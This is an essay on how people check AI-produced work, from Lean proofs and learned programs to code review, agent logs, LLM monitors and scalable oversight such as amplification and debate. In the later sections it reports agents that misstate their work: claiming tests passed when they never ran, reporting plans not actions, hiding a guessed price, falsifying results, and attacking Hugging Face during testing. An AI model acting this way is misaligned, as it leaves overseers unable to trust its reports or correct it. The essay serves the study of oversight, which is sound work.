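On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released a much larger collection by an unnamed model. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that the company gave the model about 4,000 problems and published 722 manuscripts, sorted into 372 groups of related results. Only about 42% of the main results have a formal proof in Lean, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026).

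OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day. A sign error had invalidated an argument in one of them and affected two related papers, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*. The company also revised 14 others. OpenAI credits an internal audit with finding the problems, according to Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*, while Infobae credits outside experts.

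Three withdrawals out of 722 manuscripts is 0.4%, but this doesn't measure how often the model is wrong, because it counts only the errors that somebody noticed within a day. OpenAI also published only the results that it considered significant. The mathematician Andrew Sutherland told reporters that he expects most of the proofs to be correct or fixable, but some to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He is concerned about the proofs that have no formal version, and he wants OpenAI to publish the problems that the model failed to solve.

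Reading the remaining proofs will be slow. Mohammed Abouzaid helps run First Proof, a project that tests language models on research mathematics. In Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future*, he says the results were hard to check and contained mistakes that no person who understood the words would make. Experts can usually concentrate on the difficult steps of a colleague's proof, but with proofs like these they may have to check the easy steps just as carefully.

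The independent assessments so far are comments on individual papers. Roland Bauerschmidt called some of the texts AI slop, while Hector Pasten found that the papers he looked at cited other people's work better. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who tried to read the solution to one of his favourite problems and found it unintelligible. The panel of mathematicians that OpenAI consulted has not endorsed the findings.

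None of this shows what share of the manuscripts is correct. If a result has a formal proof, a reader who has examined the statement, definitions and axioms can know that it is true, even without understanding the paper. For the other results, readers have to judge the argument themselves or rely on what they know about the model, and nobody outside OpenAI has the data to estimate its reliability well.

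### Knowing that a result holds and understanding why

A formal proof of every result would still not have satisfied the colleague who wanted to read about his favourite problem. William Thurston made this point about the four-colour theorem in *On proof and progress in mathematics* (1994). He thought the controversy had little to do with doubts about the proof, and that people wanted to understand the proof as well as know the theorem was true. In 1998, when few mathematicians still doubted the theorem, Thomas wrote that it was "not yet fully understood".

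Even a short proof can puzzle readers. In *Death of proof greatly exaggerated*, Aaronson mentions a computer's solution of the Robbins conjecture, a problem in algebra, that fills only half a page. People can check it line by line, but it uses substitutions so strange that nobody had found them in 60 years. Aaronson contrasts it with a 2016 computer proof that takes up 200 terabytes. Only the short proof is surveyable, but a reader could be equally unsure why either result is true.

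*Correctness, Artificial Intelligence, and the Epistemic Value of Proof* (2026) argues that a formally correct proof can lack epistemic value, and that an incorrect proof can have it. For example, Kempe's proof was wrong, but Appel and Haken, and also Gonthier, used his method of swapping colours in their own proofs.

A person can also understand part of a proof. Someone who has studied the four-colour proof knows why the smallest map needing five colours would have to contain one of the arrangements, and why none of them can occur in it if the checks succeed. But they lack a single reason that covers all the checks. Secco and Pereira cite Edward Swart's reply that this is true of every proof by cases, so anyone who calls the four-colour proof unexplanatory on this ground must call the others unexplanatory too.

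Understanding why a result is true matters most when the problem changes. Someone who understands why McCarthy's function returns 91 for every whole number up to 101 can adapt the explanation to the version with 91 nested calls, but would need a new proof if they knew only that Lean had accepted one for the original function.

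## Checking programs and models that machines produce

When Lean accepts a proof, people still have to read the theorem and decide whether it means what they want. They have to do similar work for programs, rules and specifications that machines produce. Giving every symbol a definite meaning does not guarantee that people can use these artifacts correctly, although researchers often call them interpretable for that reason.

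Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL*, found 25 papers from 2012 to 2022 that claimed people could interpret specifications in temporal logic, a formal language for stating what must happen and when. None of them included an experiment in which anyone but the paper's own authors tried to interpret a specification.

### Testing whether people can use a learned program

In 1988, the AI researcher Donald Michie graded machine learning systems by what people can get out of them. A weak learner improves at its task as it sees more data. A strong learner also expresses what it has learned in symbolic form. An ultra-strong learner teaches it to people, who then do better than if they had studied the data alone. As *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) points out, this lets researchers measure the value of an explanation.

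Stephen Muggleton, Ute Schmid and colleagues turned Michie's highest grade into a test in 2018. People study a program briefly, then use it to classify new cases without looking at it again. The researchers defined the program's comprehensibility for a group of people as the group's average accuracy on those cases. *Survey of explainable machine learning with visual and granular methods beyond quasi-explanations* (2020) reproduces this definition and that of inspection time, the average time people study the program before using it.

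The programs came from inductive logic programming, a kind of machine learning that produces rules. Given some families and a few examples of ancestors, such a system might learn these two:

```
X is an ancestor of Y if X is a parent of Y.
X is an ancestor of Y if X is a parent of Z and Z is an ancestor of Y.
```

The first rule is the base case and the second is recursive. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* reports that people in the 2018 experiment could not reliably work out this kind of relational concept from examples alone, but could apply the learned definition to new cases.

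Such a test is much better evidence than people's opinions of how clear a program is, but it measures something between tracing and comprehension. Someone who had memorised the two ancestor rules could get full marks by tracing them for each new family, without asking why they are right. A low score is ambiguous too, because people may have understood a program and then forgotten part of it.

### When a correct explanation does harm

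In *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning*, Ai, Muggleton and colleagues (2020) used a similar test to find out whether a correct explanation can make people worse at a task. They invented the Island Game, which is noughts and crosses made to look like a different game. Players take turns occupying nine territories, and win by holding a whole island or three territories with the same resource. They disguised the game because many adults already play noughts and crosses well, and three earlier trials with the ordinary game had shown no consistent effect.

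A learning system called MIPlain produced rules for winning in one, two or three moves. It could use the idea of a pair, which is two of a player's marks in a line whose third square is empty. Using pairs keeps the rule for winning in two moves short: the player makes a move that gives them two pairs and leaves the opponent with none. The opponent then can't win at once and can block only one of the player's pairs.

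An older system, MIGO, could not use pairs. Its rule amounts to making a move after which the opponent cannot win immediately and cannot stop the player from winning on the next turn. To apply it, a player has to imagine the opponent's possible replies one at a time and look for a winning move after each. A player who counts pairs can skip this nested search and just look at the board.

MIPlain's rule for winning in three moves contains its rule for winning in two. The player makes exactly one pair, the opponent blocks it, and the resulting position must be one the player can win in two moves.

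Participants chose moves in 15 positions, practised on other positions, then chose moves in rotated or flipped versions of the first 15. During practice, everyone learned which of two moves was correct, and some also saw an explanation in words and pictures based on MIPlain's rules. Ai and colleagues analysed the results of 58 people from Amazon Mechanical Turk whose scores on the first 15 positions were neither very high nor very low. Half of them had seen explanations.

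On positions they could win in two moves, people who had seen explanations did better than those who had only practised (p = 0.028). The explanations made no detectable difference on positions they could win in one move. On positions they could win in three moves, people's accuracy fell after they saw the explanations (p = 0.005).

In another part of the study, 30 people online and 13 students described the strategy behind some of their moves. None of the 86 descriptions for wins in three moves met the researchers' standard for a good answer.

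Ai and colleagues explain the results with what they call a cognitive window, which sets two limits on a helpful explanation. The first concerns the number of programs a learner might have to consider. Suppose that each rule follows one of m templates with at most j conditions, and that any of p basic concepts can fill each place. The number of possible programs with n rules is then

mⁿ × p^((1 + j)n).

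MIPlain had four templates with up to two conditions, and the researchers counted two basic concepts, which allows 1,024 programs with two rules, about a million with four, and about 34 billion with seven. From the written answers, they estimated that the online participants could manage two rules and the students four. The rule for winning in three moves becomes seven rules when everything inside it is written out.

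The second limit concerns the work of applying the rule. The researchers measure this work by counting the symbols in every term that a computer would put on its execution stack. Finding one legal move in noughts and crosses, for instance, takes 34 symbols: 12 for the question, 21 for the answer with both boards written out, and 1 for reporting success. If applying a rule takes as many symbols as solving the problem from the basic concepts, the explanation shouldn't help. That would explain the result for wins in one move, where a player can simply look for the winning square.

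The window fits the results well, but partly because the researchers estimated the first limit from the same experiment. The number of possible programs also has no obvious relevance to people who have just seen the right one. A simpler explanation is that people remembered only part of the longest rule. Someone who recalls that they should make exactly one pair but forgets what the position must look like after the block could well choose a worse move than someone who never heard the rule.

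### Teaching the parts first

If long rules overload people, teaching the shorter rules inside them first might help. Ai, Langer and colleagues (2022), in *Explanatory machine learning for sequential human teaching*, tried this with merge sort, an algorithm that sorts a list by combining shorter sorted lists. Its two parts are both recursive:

```
To merge two sorted rows, move the lighter of their first fruits to a new row,
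then merge what is left.
To sort, merge the rows two at a time, then sort the resulting rows,
until only one row remains.
```

Both rules are tail-recursive. The learning system needed five rules for sorting if it started from scratch, but only three if it had already learned to merge.

Participants could compare the hidden weights of fruits two at a time on a balance. Some learned to merge before learning to sort, and others learned to sort first. Half of each group saw explanations of merging. The analysis covered 79 of the 124 participants, all with middling scores on a reasoning test.

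People who learned to merge first were significantly better at sorting (p = 0.001). This supports teaching the parts first, but the timing of the sorting test may also explain the result. The test always came at the end, so people who had learned to merge first took it right after practising sorting, while the others had practised merging in between. The explanations had no significant effect on either merging or sorting.

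Ai and colleagues also compared the pairs of fruits that people weighed with the pairs that 24 sorting algorithms would have weighed. Two of these algorithms, merge sort and quicksort, divide the list into parts. Among people who learned to merge first, the share of attempts that resembled either one rose from 18% in practice to 28% in the test. For the others, it rose from 22% to 24%. The researchers describe this as novices rediscovering divide-and-conquer methods, though most attempts in every group resembled neither algorithm.

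In the earlier experiments, researchers used templates or manual adjustments to turn learned rules into readable explanations. *Ultra Strong Machine Learning* (2025) tried using language models to write them. It compared people who learned on their own, with the models' explanations, or with short explanations by experts, and concluded that the models' explanations were not yet enough to teach the strategy.

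### Following one case through a model

Some models are simple enough for a person to work through by hand. A decision tree classifies a case by asking yes-or-no questions, and each answer determines the next question. The number of questions in a full tree doubles with every extra level, but a single case follows only one path:

| Depth of a full tree | Questions for one case | Questions in the whole tree |
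|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 7 |
| 5 | 5 | 31 |
| 10 | 10 | 1,023 |

Tracing a case takes little work even in a large decision tree, because the reader never has to come back to an earlier question and depth therefore puts hardly any load on memory. Understanding the tree as a whole is harder. If a lender uses a tree to decide on loans, a reader may have to check hundreds of paths to find out whether the lender could ever reject an applicant with no debts. Ai and colleagues mention that early learning programs produced decision trees for chess endgames that were so complex that chess experts had difficulty understanding them.

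A weighted sum has nearly the opposite properties. With 20 inputs, a person needs 20 multiplications and 19 additions to score one case. But if an input has a positive weight, they can tell without calculating anything that raising it always raises the score. A small neural network with 20 inputs, ten hidden units and one output takes 210 multiplications per case, and a person usually can't tell from a single weight how an input affects the score. How much work it takes to simulate a model by hand is therefore a poor guide to how well someone can understand the model as a whole.

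### Judging whether a specification is safe

Siu and colleagues asked people about all possible cases at once. In their version of capture the flag, a blue team has to fetch a flag and bring it home while avoiding red robots, which never move. A specification restricts the plans that blue may follow, and it is valid only if every plan it permits wins the game. This one, which is simpler than those in the experiment, has a gap:

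```
At every step up to 20, stay away from the red robots.
At some step up to 20, be at the flag.
At some step up to 20, be at home.
```

If blue starts at home, it meets the last condition before it moves. It could then walk to the flag and stay there, which satisfies the specification without winning. To prevent this, the author has to nest one condition inside another, so that blue must be at the flag at some step and at home at some later step.

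The experiment had 62 participants, 13 of whom said they were familiar with formal methods, the mathematical techniques for specifying and checking systems. After practice questions with feedback, each person judged 30 combinations of a starting position and a specification. They could answer that the specification was valid, that no plan could satisfy it, or that it allowed blue to lose. They earned more for each correct answer.

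On average, participants got 45% right. Half of the specifications were valid, so always answering "valid" would have scored about 50%. People leaned towards that answer. Most of their answers about valid specifications were right, but most were wrong about those that allowed blue to lose, which is the most dangerous kind of mistake for a real robot. They were almost as confident in their wrong answers as in their right ones.

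Participants saw each specification as a formula, as English text with indented blocks, or as a decision tree. The format made no significant difference. This makes sense if the symbols were not the main obstacle. Readers can learn what each condition means from an English translation, but they still have to search for a plan that meets all the conditions but still loses.

Neither nesting (two to four levels) nor length (17 to 49 symbols) had a significant effect on accuracy. Both could still matter, because the range of nesting was narrow and accuracy was already so low that harder specifications could not have reduced it much.

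Familiarity with formal methods helped, but its correlation with accuracy was weak (0.28). Siu and colleagues recommend training people to validate specifications, and say researchers should test whether the training works. The earlier research they review gives mixed evidence on whether training helps. In one group of studies of computer scientists trained in Z, another specification language, years of experience predicted accuracy best. Short courses helped people read specifications, but not interpret them correctly. In another study, students on a course about specification and verification recognised 89% of symbols in Z but interpreted only 63% of incomplete operations correctly.

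Mathematicians reading a theorem statement in their own field probably do much better, because they have far more practice than most of these participants. But the experiment is a reason not to assume that a system is safe just because a person approved its specification and a proof or automatic check showed that the system meets it.

### Reading only the top level

People can also feel that they understand a program because its difficult parts are hidden. In *Recursive Visual Programming*, Ge, Subramanian and colleagues (2023) had a language model write programs that answer questions about pictures. The model usually writes the whole program at once, but in the recursive method it can leave a smaller question for later and write a separate program for it when the first one runs.

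The researchers showed 15 people programs of both kinds for five questions and timed how long they took to grasp the general intent. People were faster with the recursive programs, but they saw only the top-level function of each. They were comparing an outline with a complete program. Here is a similar outline:

```python
def both(image):
    board = recursive_query(image, "Is there a black skateboard?")
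    bike = recursive_query(image, "Is there a motorcycle?")
    return "yes" if board and bike else "no"
```

Anyone who knows a little Python can see what this function is for. It works if the inner programs return `True` or `False`, but if they return the words "yes" and "no", it answers "yes" for every picture, because Python treats any non-empty text as true. Ge and colleagues found this kind of confusion in the model's programs, and got better results when each call stated what type of answer it expected.

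In a sample of 50 wrong answers from recursive programs, 22% were traced to faulty logic inside the inner functions and 18% to faulty logic between functions. Someone who reads only the top level cannot find a fault inside an inner function.

In a proof by induction, the reader needs to check only one level because every inner call runs the same function. When a model writes a new program for each inner call, a reader who has checked one program still can't be certain about the next.

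### Reviewing more code than before

Software teams usually submit changes as pull requests, which a colleague can comment on and approve before the change is merged into the main code. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, followed 802 developers at one software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company set a target of doubling the number of merged pull requests per engineer with the help of AI. It reached the target in the tenth month, by which time AI wrote about 90% of the pull requests, according to the company's labels.

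| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21 | 44 |
| Median lines changed in a pull request | 35 | 61 |
| Pull requests with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests with a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Pull requests with an automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

The number of pull requests grew by a factor of 3.1, but the number of reviewers grew by a factor of only 1.5. Based on these figures, people commented on roughly two thirds more pull requests than before, while the number that no person reviewed grew about ninefold. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month and approved about twice as many without a comment.

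The detailed comparisons suggest that people don't simply approve AI-written code without checking it. Among pull requests by the same developer in the same month, those with the AI label were no less likely to get a human review. After the target was set, they received about 9% more comments, adjusted for size, and took about 20% longer to get from the first review to a merge. Human review seems to have become rarer because there was more code, regardless of who or what wrote it.

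The share of pull requests that undid earlier changes fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to fix a bug than to add a feature in the two weeks after merging AI-written code. He and colleagues see this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but acknowledge that their measures miss defects, incidents and code that is hard to maintain. The company was also unusually keen on AI and did not limit what developers spent on the tools, so results may differ at other companies.

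*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) analysed open-source code from 224 organisations that develop AI or have notable AI projects. People other than the author reviewed about 80% of pull requests that showed no signs of AI use. The rate was typically about 8 percentage points lower for those that did, but this gap disappeared when the analysis gave each contributor equal weight, so a few prolific contributors may account for much of it. Among the contributors whom the study calls fleet operators, the review rate was already only about 50% in early 2024, before AI agents were in use, and it later fell below 30%.

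*On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests that people wrote with an AI were closed without an explicit review. About two thirds came from people who did not own the code they were changing. These pull requests got less scrutiny than those from core members, although one would expect them to need more.

A review rate measures how often people looked at code, not how well they understood it. People can look carefully and still miss a lot. In a debugging experiment by Benander, Benander and Sang, many people missed the one bug in a short C function, although they knew it was there. A reviewer with a queue of 61-line changes doesn't know whether a given change contains a bug.

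Researchers could test what reviewers still catch by planting known defects in AI-written changes and varying how many changes each person reviews per day. If reviewers found as many defects on busy days, their approvals without comment would probably reflect quick understanding. If they found fewer, the company's stable figures for reverted changes would be much less reassuring.

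## Reading the records of AI agents

A reviewer of AI-written code can read the code itself, but someone who asks an AI agent to compare prices or look into a question often gets only a short answer. To judge that answer, they have to read the agent record, which is the log of the agent's plans, actions, results and summaries.

An agent consists of a language model and software that lets the model act. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent's work as a loop in which the agent plans how to make progress, acts with its tools, observes the outcome and repeats. A tool might be a search engine, a web browser or a program that runs code.

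### Tasks inside tasks

An agent's work becomes a nested computation when a step in its plan becomes a separate task. The agent may give that task to another agent, which makes its own plan and may give parts of it to further agents. Each agent waits for results from the level below and then sends a summary to the level above, so the waiting tasks form something like a call stack.

Suppose a teacher asks an agent which of two museums would cost less for 30 pupils and 3 adults. The agent has other agents price each museum, and they have further agents look up the tickets. Here is part of the record, with the result that each agent returned:

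```
Which museum is cheaper?         "The science museum (£288, not £315)"
    Price the history museum     "£315"
    Price the science museum     "£288"
        Find the adult price     "£16"
        Find the pupil price     "£8, assuming pupils pay half"
```

The arithmetic is right, since 30 × £8 + 3 × £16 is £288. But the £8 is a guess, because the museum's website didn't list a price for pupils. The agent that priced the science museum used the number without reporting that it was a guess, so the assumption never reached the top-level agent. If pupils pay more than £8.90, the history museum is cheaper. At £10, for example, the science museum would come to £348. Reid's group warns that early errors in a long plan compound over every later step.

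A reader can trust `fib(4)` even though it returns only a number, because a proof by induction covers every inner call. Nobody has such a proof for an agent that looks up a ticket price, and if the agent guessed the price, it may not say so in the text it returns.

The teacher could overlook the guess for several reasons, and each calls for a different remedy:

| Reason | Where the guess is | What would help |
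|---|---|---|
| Nesting | Two levels below the summary she reads | Agents that pass their assumptions upward |
| Length | In the text she reads, among hundreds of other entries | A shorter text or a good way to search it |
| Inattention | In plain view | More time, or a reason to look |
| Unfaithful text | Nowhere, because the agent gave £8 as the listed price | Checking the museum's website |

### Three studies of people checking an agent

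*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of people using Magentic-UI, an agent that works in a web browser and displays its steps, screenshots and summaries. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology firm who had some experience with agents.

In the first study, people ran three tasks at once. They could edit the agent's plan, take over the browser or try again.

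| Task | Wrong final results |
|---|---|
| Add a Hawaiian pizza to an online order | 1 of 9 |
| List all the tuna appetisers on a recipe site | 5 of 10 |
| Work out what a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium | 10 of 12 |

The aquarium task often went wrong in the same way as the museum example. In six attempts, the agent couldn't find the price of a youth ticket and estimated it. Three people noticed, but none of them reached the right answer. The agent also assumed that the family lived outside Washington State, which affects the price. Only two people noticed this, one because the agent asked and the other because they happened to be watching at the time.

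These mistakes had several causes. The person who got the pizza order wrong had read unfaithful text in the log, which recorded the agent adding three items to the cart when the browser showed only two. Another participant saw that the agent was not using the aquarium's official website but decided to trust it anyway. The missed estimates are harder to classify. Several people concentrated on the final answer instead of the steps, so they may have read past the entry about the youth ticket or never reached it.

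In the second study, 12 people judged whether an agent's finished answers were correct, using three kinds of summary. A flowchart showed the agent's actions in order. A citation summary explained the answer in prose, with links to screenshots. A specification listed the requirements the answer had to meet and the assumptions the agent had made. They could also read the full record at any time.

| Summary | Wrong answers judged correctly | Right answers judged correctly | Mean time |
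|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 9 of 23 (39%) | 92% | 391 s |
| Citation | 12 of 23 (52%) | 83% | 390 s |
| Specification | 15 of 23 (65%) | 100% | 525 s |

People found the fewest errors with the flowchart. Those who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process looked reasonable. A flowchart of the museum task would look reasonable too, because pricing both museums and comparing the totals is the right plan, and the mistake is inside one of the steps. However, each kind of summary came with its own three tasks, so the flowchart tasks may have been harder. People also spent longest with the specification, which could explain part of its advantage.

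For the third study, the researchers built an interface that linked a specification to the full record. Twelve new participants judged four answers with this interface and four with the ordinary one. Half the answers were wrong. The researchers reported the differences as Hedges' g, which measures the gap between two averages in standard deviations.

When people found an error, they took 230 seconds on average with the new interface and 271 with the ordinary one (g = −0.65). With so few participants, this difference could be due to chance. Overall accuracy was similar, at 77% with the new interface and 73% with the ordinary one (g = 0.18). But when people missed an error, they were more confident with the new interface (g = 0.85).

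We can calculate from the published averages that the new interface, which listed the agent's assumptions and linked them to the evidence, didn't help people catch more errors. With each interface, people made 24 judgements of wrong answers and recognised 13 as wrong. The whole difference in accuracy comes from two right answers that people rejected with the ordinary interface.

It also seems to have made people's confidence less informative. These are the average ratings, on a scale from 1 to 7, when people accepted an answer:

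| Interface | The answer was right | The answer was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 5.05 | 3.64 |
| New | 4.71 | 4.82 |

People using the ordinary interface felt less sure about the wrong answers they accepted than about the right ones, and that doubt could prompt them to check again. Those using the new interface were about equally sure of both.

One possible reason is that the new interface put a green check mark next to each requirement the agent reported meeting, even when the agent was wrong. People also tended to check the parts that were easy to verify, such as arithmetic, and missed errors elsewhere. Many did the task themselves in the browser, which few people would do outside a study, and this may have hidden some of the difference between the interfaces.

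### How developers oversee agents at work

For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu interviewed 17 experienced developers in July and August 2025 about how they keep control of coding agents. Twelve of the developers worked at the same company as the researchers. The developers set limits before the agent started, planned the work with it and reviewed the result, but they rarely watched it work. Most never looked at its reasoning on their own initiative, and those who did only skimmed it.

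Dhanorkar and colleagues suspect this was partly because developers gave agents small tasks, which finish quickly and are easy to test. Splitting the work by hand also removes some of the nesting. A developer who chose the pieces knows how they fit together and reads each result directly, instead of a summary that has passed through several agents.

Reviewing took more work. One developer read and approved every line. When an agent fixed a problem, developers felt they had to review all the code again, because the agent might have changed other parts as well. To save time, several judged the work by the agent's plan, assuming the agent had followed it.

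### Plans, logs and reports

Evidence from real coding sessions suggests that this assumption is risky. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compared what agents planned, what they did according to the log, and what they told the developer at the end, across 5,851 sessions. In sessions where the agent stated a plan, it did not carry out about 28% of the planned steps on average.

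The final reports were also short. A typical session had 59 actions, and its report made four claims, which referred to about one action in eleven on average. Most of the omissions are probably harmless, since nobody wants a report that mentions every file the agent opened. But a developer needs to know about the few actions that could change their judgement, and we can't tell from this figure how many of those the reports left out.

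The researchers also had a language model try to reconstruct the log from the report alone. The model recovered roughly a fifth of the log, even though it only had to name types of action, such as reading or writing a file. A developer who knows the project might infer more.

More worryingly, in sessions where the agent departed from its plan, the further it departed, the more the report tended to resemble the plan instead of the log (a correlation of 0.55). The measure is crude, because it sorts all actions into six types and most reports contain only a few claims, but adjusting for the lengths of the plan, log and report made little difference. A developer who compares the report with the plan may therefore find that they agree even when the agent did something else.

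Some claims had no support in the log. One agent reported that all tests had passed, although it had only searched the test files and never run them. Another reported that it had sent its changes to the shared copy of the code, but the log contained no such action. A person who checked 99 claims found support for 36 of them. This result can't be used to estimate how often reports are wrong, because the sample was not representative and an unsupported claim may still be true.

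A language model checked the same 99 claims and found support for 66. Its verdicts agreed so poorly with the person's that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich drew no conclusions from the model's verdicts on the full set of claims. This matters for anyone who wants one model to check another's report, though a stronger model might do better.

All of these problems can occur without nesting. An agent with no others below it can leave an action out of its record or falsely claim to have run a test.

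### Reading a model's reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a reader might hope that this text shows the real basis for a decision. *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts* (Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg, 2025) tested whether people can tell which steps in such a text depend on which others, using short solutions to school maths problems by DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen-3.

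The researchers removed one sentence from a solution and had the model regenerate a later sentence. If the new version differed in meaning, the later sentence depended on the removed one. Eighty people with university degrees then answered 50 questions. In each, they picked which of four earlier sentences a given sentence depended on, after seeing how the changed version would begin.

Participants got 29% of the questions right, when guessing would give 25%. The best participant scored 48%. People who took longer did no better, and neither did those with a technical background or experience with reasoning texts. Even on questions where at least half of the participants agreed, the most popular answer was right only about 40% of the time.

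One question was about a problem in which James runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week. The sentence to explain was "Each sprint is 60 meters." The right choice was the earlier sentence "Hmm, let me break this down step by step." Without it, the model would have begun "So first, maybe I should find" instead. The earlier sentence that restates the problem and mentions the 60 metres was an obvious but wrong choice.

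A reader who chose the restatement may still have followed the mathematics perfectly well. Removing it made no difference because the 60 metres was still in the original question. The test measures whether people can predict what will change a model's next sentence, not whether they can find a mistake in its argument. That skill matters most to someone who reads an agent's reasoning to learn why the agent did something, because the sentence that looks like the reason may have had no influence.

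Length and nesting can't explain these results, since the texts were short and the problems easy. Inattention is also unlikely, because people typically spent 44 seconds on a question and those who spent more did no better. People answered 38% of questions correctly for DeepSeek-R1 and 21% for Qwen-3, so 29% is not a general measure of how well people read such texts.

### A record of 70,000 messages

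Some records are too long for anyone to read, whether or not they are accurate. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how three outside reviewers spent six days at OpenAI's premises trying to establish what the agents had done. Two of the reviewers worked for METR, which evaluates AI systems, and the third worked for Redwood Research.

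About 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files. Some 63,000 were text messages, which would take 175 hours to read at ten seconds each. The reviewers also had about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents' reasoning and actions, many of them millions of tokens long (a token is a word or part of one). If the transcripts averaged a million tokens, or about 750,000 words, one person reading 250 words a minute would need 65,000 hours to read them all, which is over 30 years of full-time work.

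The reviewers therefore had AI agents do most of the reading, and these agents often managed large nested trees of other agents. The agents looked for patterns and picked out a small number of passages for people to read. METR acknowledges that the agents were much less reliable than human researchers and had worse judgement. The reviewers checked as much of the agents' work as they could, but both the transcripts and the agents' analyses were hard to interpret.

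The original problem was length, and the solution introduced nesting. Like the teacher, the reviewers relied on summaries of summaries, so an agent at the bottom of a tree could have dropped a detail they needed.

They could check some things without reading everything. To find out how complete the transcripts were, they picked 100 messages at random and looked for the action that had written each one. Sampling works well for questions about the record as a whole, but it is much worse at finding rare events. If one message in a thousand reveals something important, a random sample of 100 has about a 10% chance of including one.

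The reviewers also estimated that over 7% of the transcripts contained results that agents had deliberately falsified. The cases they found were small and obvious experiments, but they could not rule out subtler ones. This weakens the usual check on an unfaithful report, which is to compare it with the log, because the comparison is reliable only to the extent that the log is protected from the agent.

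### Linking reports to evidence

If people can't read the whole record, software might direct them to the parts that matter. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method for finding decisions that a user should verify and linking each one to the evidence for it. A program divides the record into pieces, notes where each came from, and then groups them, such as a user's request with the agent's actions and reply. A language model, called a monitor, reads the result and lists the important decisions. For the museum task, a good monitor would report the assumption about half-price tickets with a link to the entry where it first appears.

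The test used 100 real coding sessions, each cut off just before the user gave feedback on one of the agent's decisions. The monitor had to identify the decision that needed checking and point to the evidence. Eight models read the ordinary records and found at least one of the right pieces of evidence in 34% to 55% of sessions. Every model improved with the new method, and the range rose to between 37% and 61%.

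The monitors also did worse on longer records. Without the new method, the average share for three of the models fell from 67% in the shortest third of sessions to 42% in the longest third. Longer sessions may be harder in other ways too, but the result suggests that having an AI read a long record doesn't remove the problem of length.

Sun and colleagues also tried the method in a coding agent on five research tasks. In one, a test of an online connection had passed only because the agent reused an old response, and the agent disclosed this only with the method. These cases are encouraging, but there was no controlled test of whether people catch more errors with such reports. The third study of Magentic-UI is a reason for caution, because its new interface also linked assumptions to evidence. However, that interface's summaries followed the agent's own account, whereas a monitor can compare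 that account with the recorded actions.

Lotz and Wenzel (2026), in *Research with AI Agents*, also see promise in tying each intermediate step to a named source, so that a researcher can check one step without reconstructing the rest. This requires a manageable number of steps and someone to open the links. They cite evidence that when current models search the web, roughly a quarter to a half of their citations lead to a real and relevant source that doesn't support the claim.

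None of these studies measured the effect of nesting by itself. An experiment could measure it using records of equal length in which every statement is true. Some participants would read a record where the top agent made the guess about ticket prices, and others would read one where an agent two levels below made the same guess. If people missed the guess more often in the second record, nesting would be the likely cause.

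A third group could show whether it helps to make every agent pass its assumptions upward. This would have saved the teacher, but the list of assumptions gets longer as tasks grow. If an agent splits its task into five parts and each part into five lookups, with two assumptions per lookup, the top summary has to list 50 assumptions, and the teacher would have to notice the guess about pupils' tickets among 49 others.

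## Splitting oversight into parts a person can judge

The teacher with 50 assumptions to read could ask five colleagues for help. Each would check the ten assumptions behind one part of the task and report whether that part is sound, so she would read only five reports. A colleague whose part was still too big could split it again. Nobody would have to look at more than one level, however large the task was.

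Scalable oversight methods are meant to let people judge AI work that they could not check unaided. Several of them use recursion to split the work into parts a person can judge. Two of the best-known proposals, iterated amplification and debate, date from 2018.

### Iterated amplification

Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, proposed training a model on answers that a person works out with help from copies of the same model:

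1. A person gets a question, such as what the largest risks are in a hundred-page design document.
2. The person asks smaller questions, such as what the risks are in each chapter, and copies of the current model answer them.
3. The person combines these answers into an answer to the original question.
4. The model learns to give the combined answer directly.
5. The process starts again with the improved model.

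At first the model's answers are useless, so the person can answer only questions that need no help. Once the model has learned to answer those, the person can use its answers to work out slightly harder ones. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, the researcher Beth Barnes describes the model as imitating a person doing small tasks, then a tree of depth 2, and eventually a very large tree.

At each step, the person deals with only one question and the answers directly below it. But the trained model may reach its answers in a completely different way from the person, in which case nobody can check them level by level.

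Christiano and his co-authors tested the method on five toy problems. In one, a rule sends each of 64 numbers to another, and the model has to say where a number ends up after up to 64 steps. A 64-step question can be split by asking where the first 32 steps lead, then where the next 32 lead from there. The model learned all five tasks almost as fast as it did when trained on correct answers. The researchers acknowledge that the experiments don't show whether people can split real problems, because a hand-written algorithm did the splitting.

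### Debate

In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed having two models argue in front of a person, who picks the winner. The proposal depends on the claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie.

One of their examples is counting prime numbers. In a small version, Alice claims there are 19 primes from 1 to 64, when there are 18. She has to say how many are in each half of the range, and Bob picks the half with the wrong count. Alice then splits that half, and they continue until one number is left.

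| Range in dispute | Alice's count | True count | Alice's counts for the two halves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 64 | 19 | 18 | 11 and 8 |
| 33 to 64 | 8 | 7 | 4 and 4 |
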